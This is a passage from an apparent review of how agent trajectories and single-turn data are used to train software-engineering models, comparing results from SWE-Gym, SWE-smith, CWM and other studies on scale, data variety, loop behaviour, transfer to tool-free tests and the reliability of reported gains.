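| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | about 71,000 | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 22.0 | 64.0 |

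The number of trajectories grows about 145-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the teacher, the tasks and, in later rows, the student also change, so comparisons within a single study are more informative. Pan and colleagues trained their 32B model on a quarter, a half and all of their trajectories, and its score rose each time. The SWE-smith researchers also trained their model on 500 trajectories, and it scored 28.2 per cent, 12 points lower than with ten times as many. Part of that difference may come from a better teacher for the larger set, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o generated the smaller one.

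The variety of projects in the training data also matters. With 700 trajectories in every run, the SWE-smith researchers found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, from four to 100. More tasks did not always help, however. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* applied the same training procedure to the older SWE-smith and SWE-Gym datasets, and training on SWE-smith gave slightly lower scores despite its having far more tasks.

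Open datasets have kept growing. *SERA* (2026) released 200,000 synthetic trajectories and a 32B agent that resolves 54.2 per cent of issues. Producing the agent, including its data, cost about $2,000. *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on CoderForge-Preview, which has 258,000 trajectories, including 103,000 failures. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) ran an agent on more than a million tasks to produce data for mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning.

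These results show that training on more trajectories helps, but they don't show whether trajectories help more than single answers, because neither SWE-Gym nor SWE-smith includes a model trained only on the final patches, the equivalent of the final-code model in *3DCodeFactory*.

### What the trajectories teach

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that much of the early gain came from learning how to organise the work. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier issues, the untrained 32B model resolved 3.0 per cent when it chose its own actions and 19.0 per cent when it followed a fixed workflow. Training on the 491 trajectories raised the model's score without the workflow to 15.3 per cent, still below the untrained model's score with the workflow.

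Training also made agents less likely to get stuck in loops. The share of runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the model repeated the same action three times in a row fell from 29.4 to 23.8 per cent for the 32B model and from 39.6 to 21.0 per cent for the 7B model. The model trained on SWE-smith still looped often, with at least ten similar commands in a row in over a quarter of its runs, compared with under 4 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Runs with sequences of that length failed 89 per cent of the time.

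Training a model on its own successes did not always improve it. When Pan and colleagues added 868 successful trajectories from their trained model to the original 491, the score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3 to 8.7 per cent. *CWM* (2025) reports more success from alternating RL and SFT on Meta's model. In each round, the developers improved the model with RL, selected its best trajectories, and used them to fine-tune the model from before RL. They preferred long trajectories that passed all the hidden tests without a tool error. Over successive rounds, the fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30 to 37 and then 43 per cent. The two results don't conflict, because Meta's developers had improved their model with RL before it generated the data, and they selected trajectories more strictly.

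Longer trajectories may teach more. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) compared training on the shortest and longest quarters of a set of successful trajectories. The two training sets were the same size, and the longer trajectories produced a much better agent. The longer trajectories presumably also had more tokens and came from harder tasks. Difficulty alone seems an unlikely explanation, because *SWE-smith* found no clear trend when it varied the estimated difficulty of tasks across sets of 500 trajectories.

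Longer trajectories help only if their steps are useful. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) selected 1,800 SWE-Gym trajectories for effective steps and short length. Agents trained on them scored up to 10.8 points higher than agents trained on trajectories chosen only because they succeeded, and cost about 15 per cent less to run.

### Single-turn skills before agent training

If an agent mostly needs ordinary programming skill plus some practice at organising its work, developers could teach that skill first with single-turn data. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5 72B. They split the task of fixing an issue into separate problems with one prompt and one answer each, such as finding the faulty file, editing the code, or writing a test that reproduces the bug.

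Their preparation had three stages:

1. Mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, mostly derived from GitHub issues and code changes.
2. SFT on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.
3. RL on single code edits, with a reward of 1 if the edit passed the tests and 0 otherwise.

They then fine-tuned the original model and a copy from the end of each stage on up to 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories. The copy that had completed all three stages needed only about 100 trajectories (about 8 million tokens) to match the original model's best score, which had taken all 5,016 (about 400 million tokens). When fine-tuned on the full set, that copy resolved 48.6 per cent of issues on SWE-bench Verified.

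Most of this advantage was already present in the first complete fix. The researchers examined the patch in each run after the agent had finished its edit but before it reran the tests. Over three runs of 500 issues, this patch was correct 484 times for the original model and 605 times for the prepared one, after both had trained on all the trajectories. Later steps added 94 and 113 successes respectively, so the first fix accounts for 121 of the 140 extra successes. The share of failed first fixes that later steps corrected rose only from about 9 to 13 per cent. These fixes are not strictly first answers, since the agent may already have run a script to reproduce the bug.

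A model may need more than 100 multi-turn examples, because this one's mid-training data already included 20 billion tokens of synthetic text with "reasoning and agentic interaction patterns". The model saw this text four times, for a total of 80 billion tokens, over half of the mid-training. Once the copies had trained on 200 trajectories, the one taken after mid-training did about as well as those that had also gone through SFT and RL. Most of the advantage may therefore come from mid-training, which was not purely single-turn.

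Results from other laboratories' ablations are mixed. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that RL on single-turn repair also improved the model's performance as an agent, which supports the idea that these skills transfer. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a model trained for reasoning without tool-use data did much worse on most agent tests than a Qwen base model given the same cold start. Adding tool-use data to its pretraining narrowed the gap.

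*daVinci-Dev* (2026) found that a 72B model mid-trained only on trajectories resolved 47.1 per cent of issues, and that it did better only when it was also trained on data built from pull requests (proposed code changes). The developers suggest that trajectories teach a model how to interact, while pull requests supply knowledge of code and varied examples of changing it. The number of trajectories a model needs therefore depends on what it has already learned, and counting only those used in the last stage of training can greatly understate the total.

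### Transfer to tests without tools

A model may become a better software agent without becoming a better reasoner, so a stricter test is whether training on software tasks also improves its answers to other problems when it has no tools. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, found some improvement of this kind after training with no multi-turn data or code execution. Llama 3.3 70B read an issue and the full contents of the relevant files, reasoned, and wrote one edit. The reward was the textual similarity between this edit and the developer's actual edit, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the format was wrong.

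The researchers also trained an SFT model on synthetic solutions to tasks from the same pull requests, mixed with general data. In CRUXEval, a model must predict a short function's output, or find an input that produces a given output, without running the function. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| CRUXEval, output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
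| CRUXEval, input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| MATH, required answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, either of two formats | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

RL raised the MATH score by 10.5 points when answers had to follow the required format, but by only 2.8 when the researchers also accepted another common format. Nearly three quarters of the apparent gain therefore came from following the required format. The CRUXEval gains are larger, but SFT produced most of them too. Even so, these results provide a baseline for agent training. If a multi-turn agent improves by a few points in mathematics, single-turn training on the same software tasks might have produced the same gain.

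*CWM* reports an ablation with real execution data. The developers trained 8B models on 6 trillion tokens of general data, then on another trillion tokens of different data mixtures. The ingredients included execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables after each line runs, and 3 million agent trajectories, which the developers did not filter for success. Each row below adds an ingredient to the mixture in the row above. The last column shows test results after a further stage of SFT.

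| Mid-training data | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added software data | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Plus execution traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Plus agent trajectories | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Execution traces raised output prediction by 29.3 points but did not improve issue repair. This transfer is narrow, because predicting a trace is almost the same task as predicting an output. Agent trajectories raised the repair score by 3.7 points and the CRUXEval input score by 3.3, so they may have slightly improved reasoning about code. The developers added the types of training data in only one order, so it is unclear whether the trajectories would help without the traces. The ablation includes no mathematics or science test.

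*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) comes closer to comparing the formats. It trained Llama 3 8B either on raw code repositories or on agent trajectories reconstructed from repositories. These trajectories were assembled after the fact, like the stitched ones in mathematics. The best model trained on them solved 37.2 per cent of HumanEval problems, against 34.8 per cent with raw code, a difference of four problems. It also did best on MATH, where all the scores were low, and matched or slightly exceeded the baseline on two sets of general reasoning questions.

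Agent training also shows little automatic transfer to tests of mathematics and science. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on household tasks in a text simulator and then tested it on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Imitating expert actions brought no consistent gain, and adding ordinary RL roughly preserved the original scores. The paper reports better reasoning with its own RL objective, which trains the model to judge actions critically. This suggests that the objective mattered more than interaction with the environment.

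In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), RL on mathematics produced most of the improvement on seven general reasoning tests, and adding interactive games raised the average a little further. The paper's method, which rewards individual moves, scored 1.43 points higher on average than GRPO.

Transfer between agent tasks is easier to find. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that one training pass over 1,700 tasks improved scores on six other coding benchmarks. But even tool use does not always transfer between subjects. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), training on general tools such as web search and calendars lowered a model's score on scientific tool use by 4.9 points. Training on scientific tools helped across disciplines, but performance without tools was harder to improve by adding data.

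### Why the gains are hard to attribute

The final 32B Code World Model solves 76.0 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, but its developers have not shown that agent training helped. Its RL stage mixed software repair with mathematics and competitive programming, and its SFT data included reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. When a model is trained on both agent data and mathematics, a high mathematics score is weak evidence about the effect of the agent data.

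The software that gives the agent its tools and instructions can affect results more than the training data under study. The same 32B model resolved 53.9 per cent of issues with its developers' own system, at most 42.6 per cent with OpenHands, and 37.6 per cent with Mini-SWE-Agent. As in the tool-calling experiment, the model may partly be learning the conventions of the test.

Small differences between scores are also uncertain. With 500 issues and a success rate of 20 per cent, the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 3.7 points that agent trajectories added in the CWM ablation amount to about 18 issues.

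*SWE-Trail* (2026) trained student models on 1,500 trajectories from an agent that read a reviewer's advice while it worked, with the advice either kept in the trajectories or removed. Unusually, it averaged results over three training runs. Removing the advice brought no consistent improvement, though the agent's actions already reflected it.

Some laboratories publish ablations of agent data. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) finds that, after similar post-training, models with agentic mid-training perform better on agent tasks than models without it. But this stage contained 340 billion tokens, so extra training may explain part of the gain. *TrajLong* (2026) keeps the number of mid-training tokens equal, and its restructured trajectories beat raw ones on all seven tests of agent work and long documents. This shows that the way developers prepare interaction data matters, but not how such data compares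 with single-turn data.

Published results probably also overrepresent successes. A developer who sees mathematics scores fall after adding agent data can change the mixture and report only the final model, although Pan and colleagues did report that training their model on its own trajectories made it worse.
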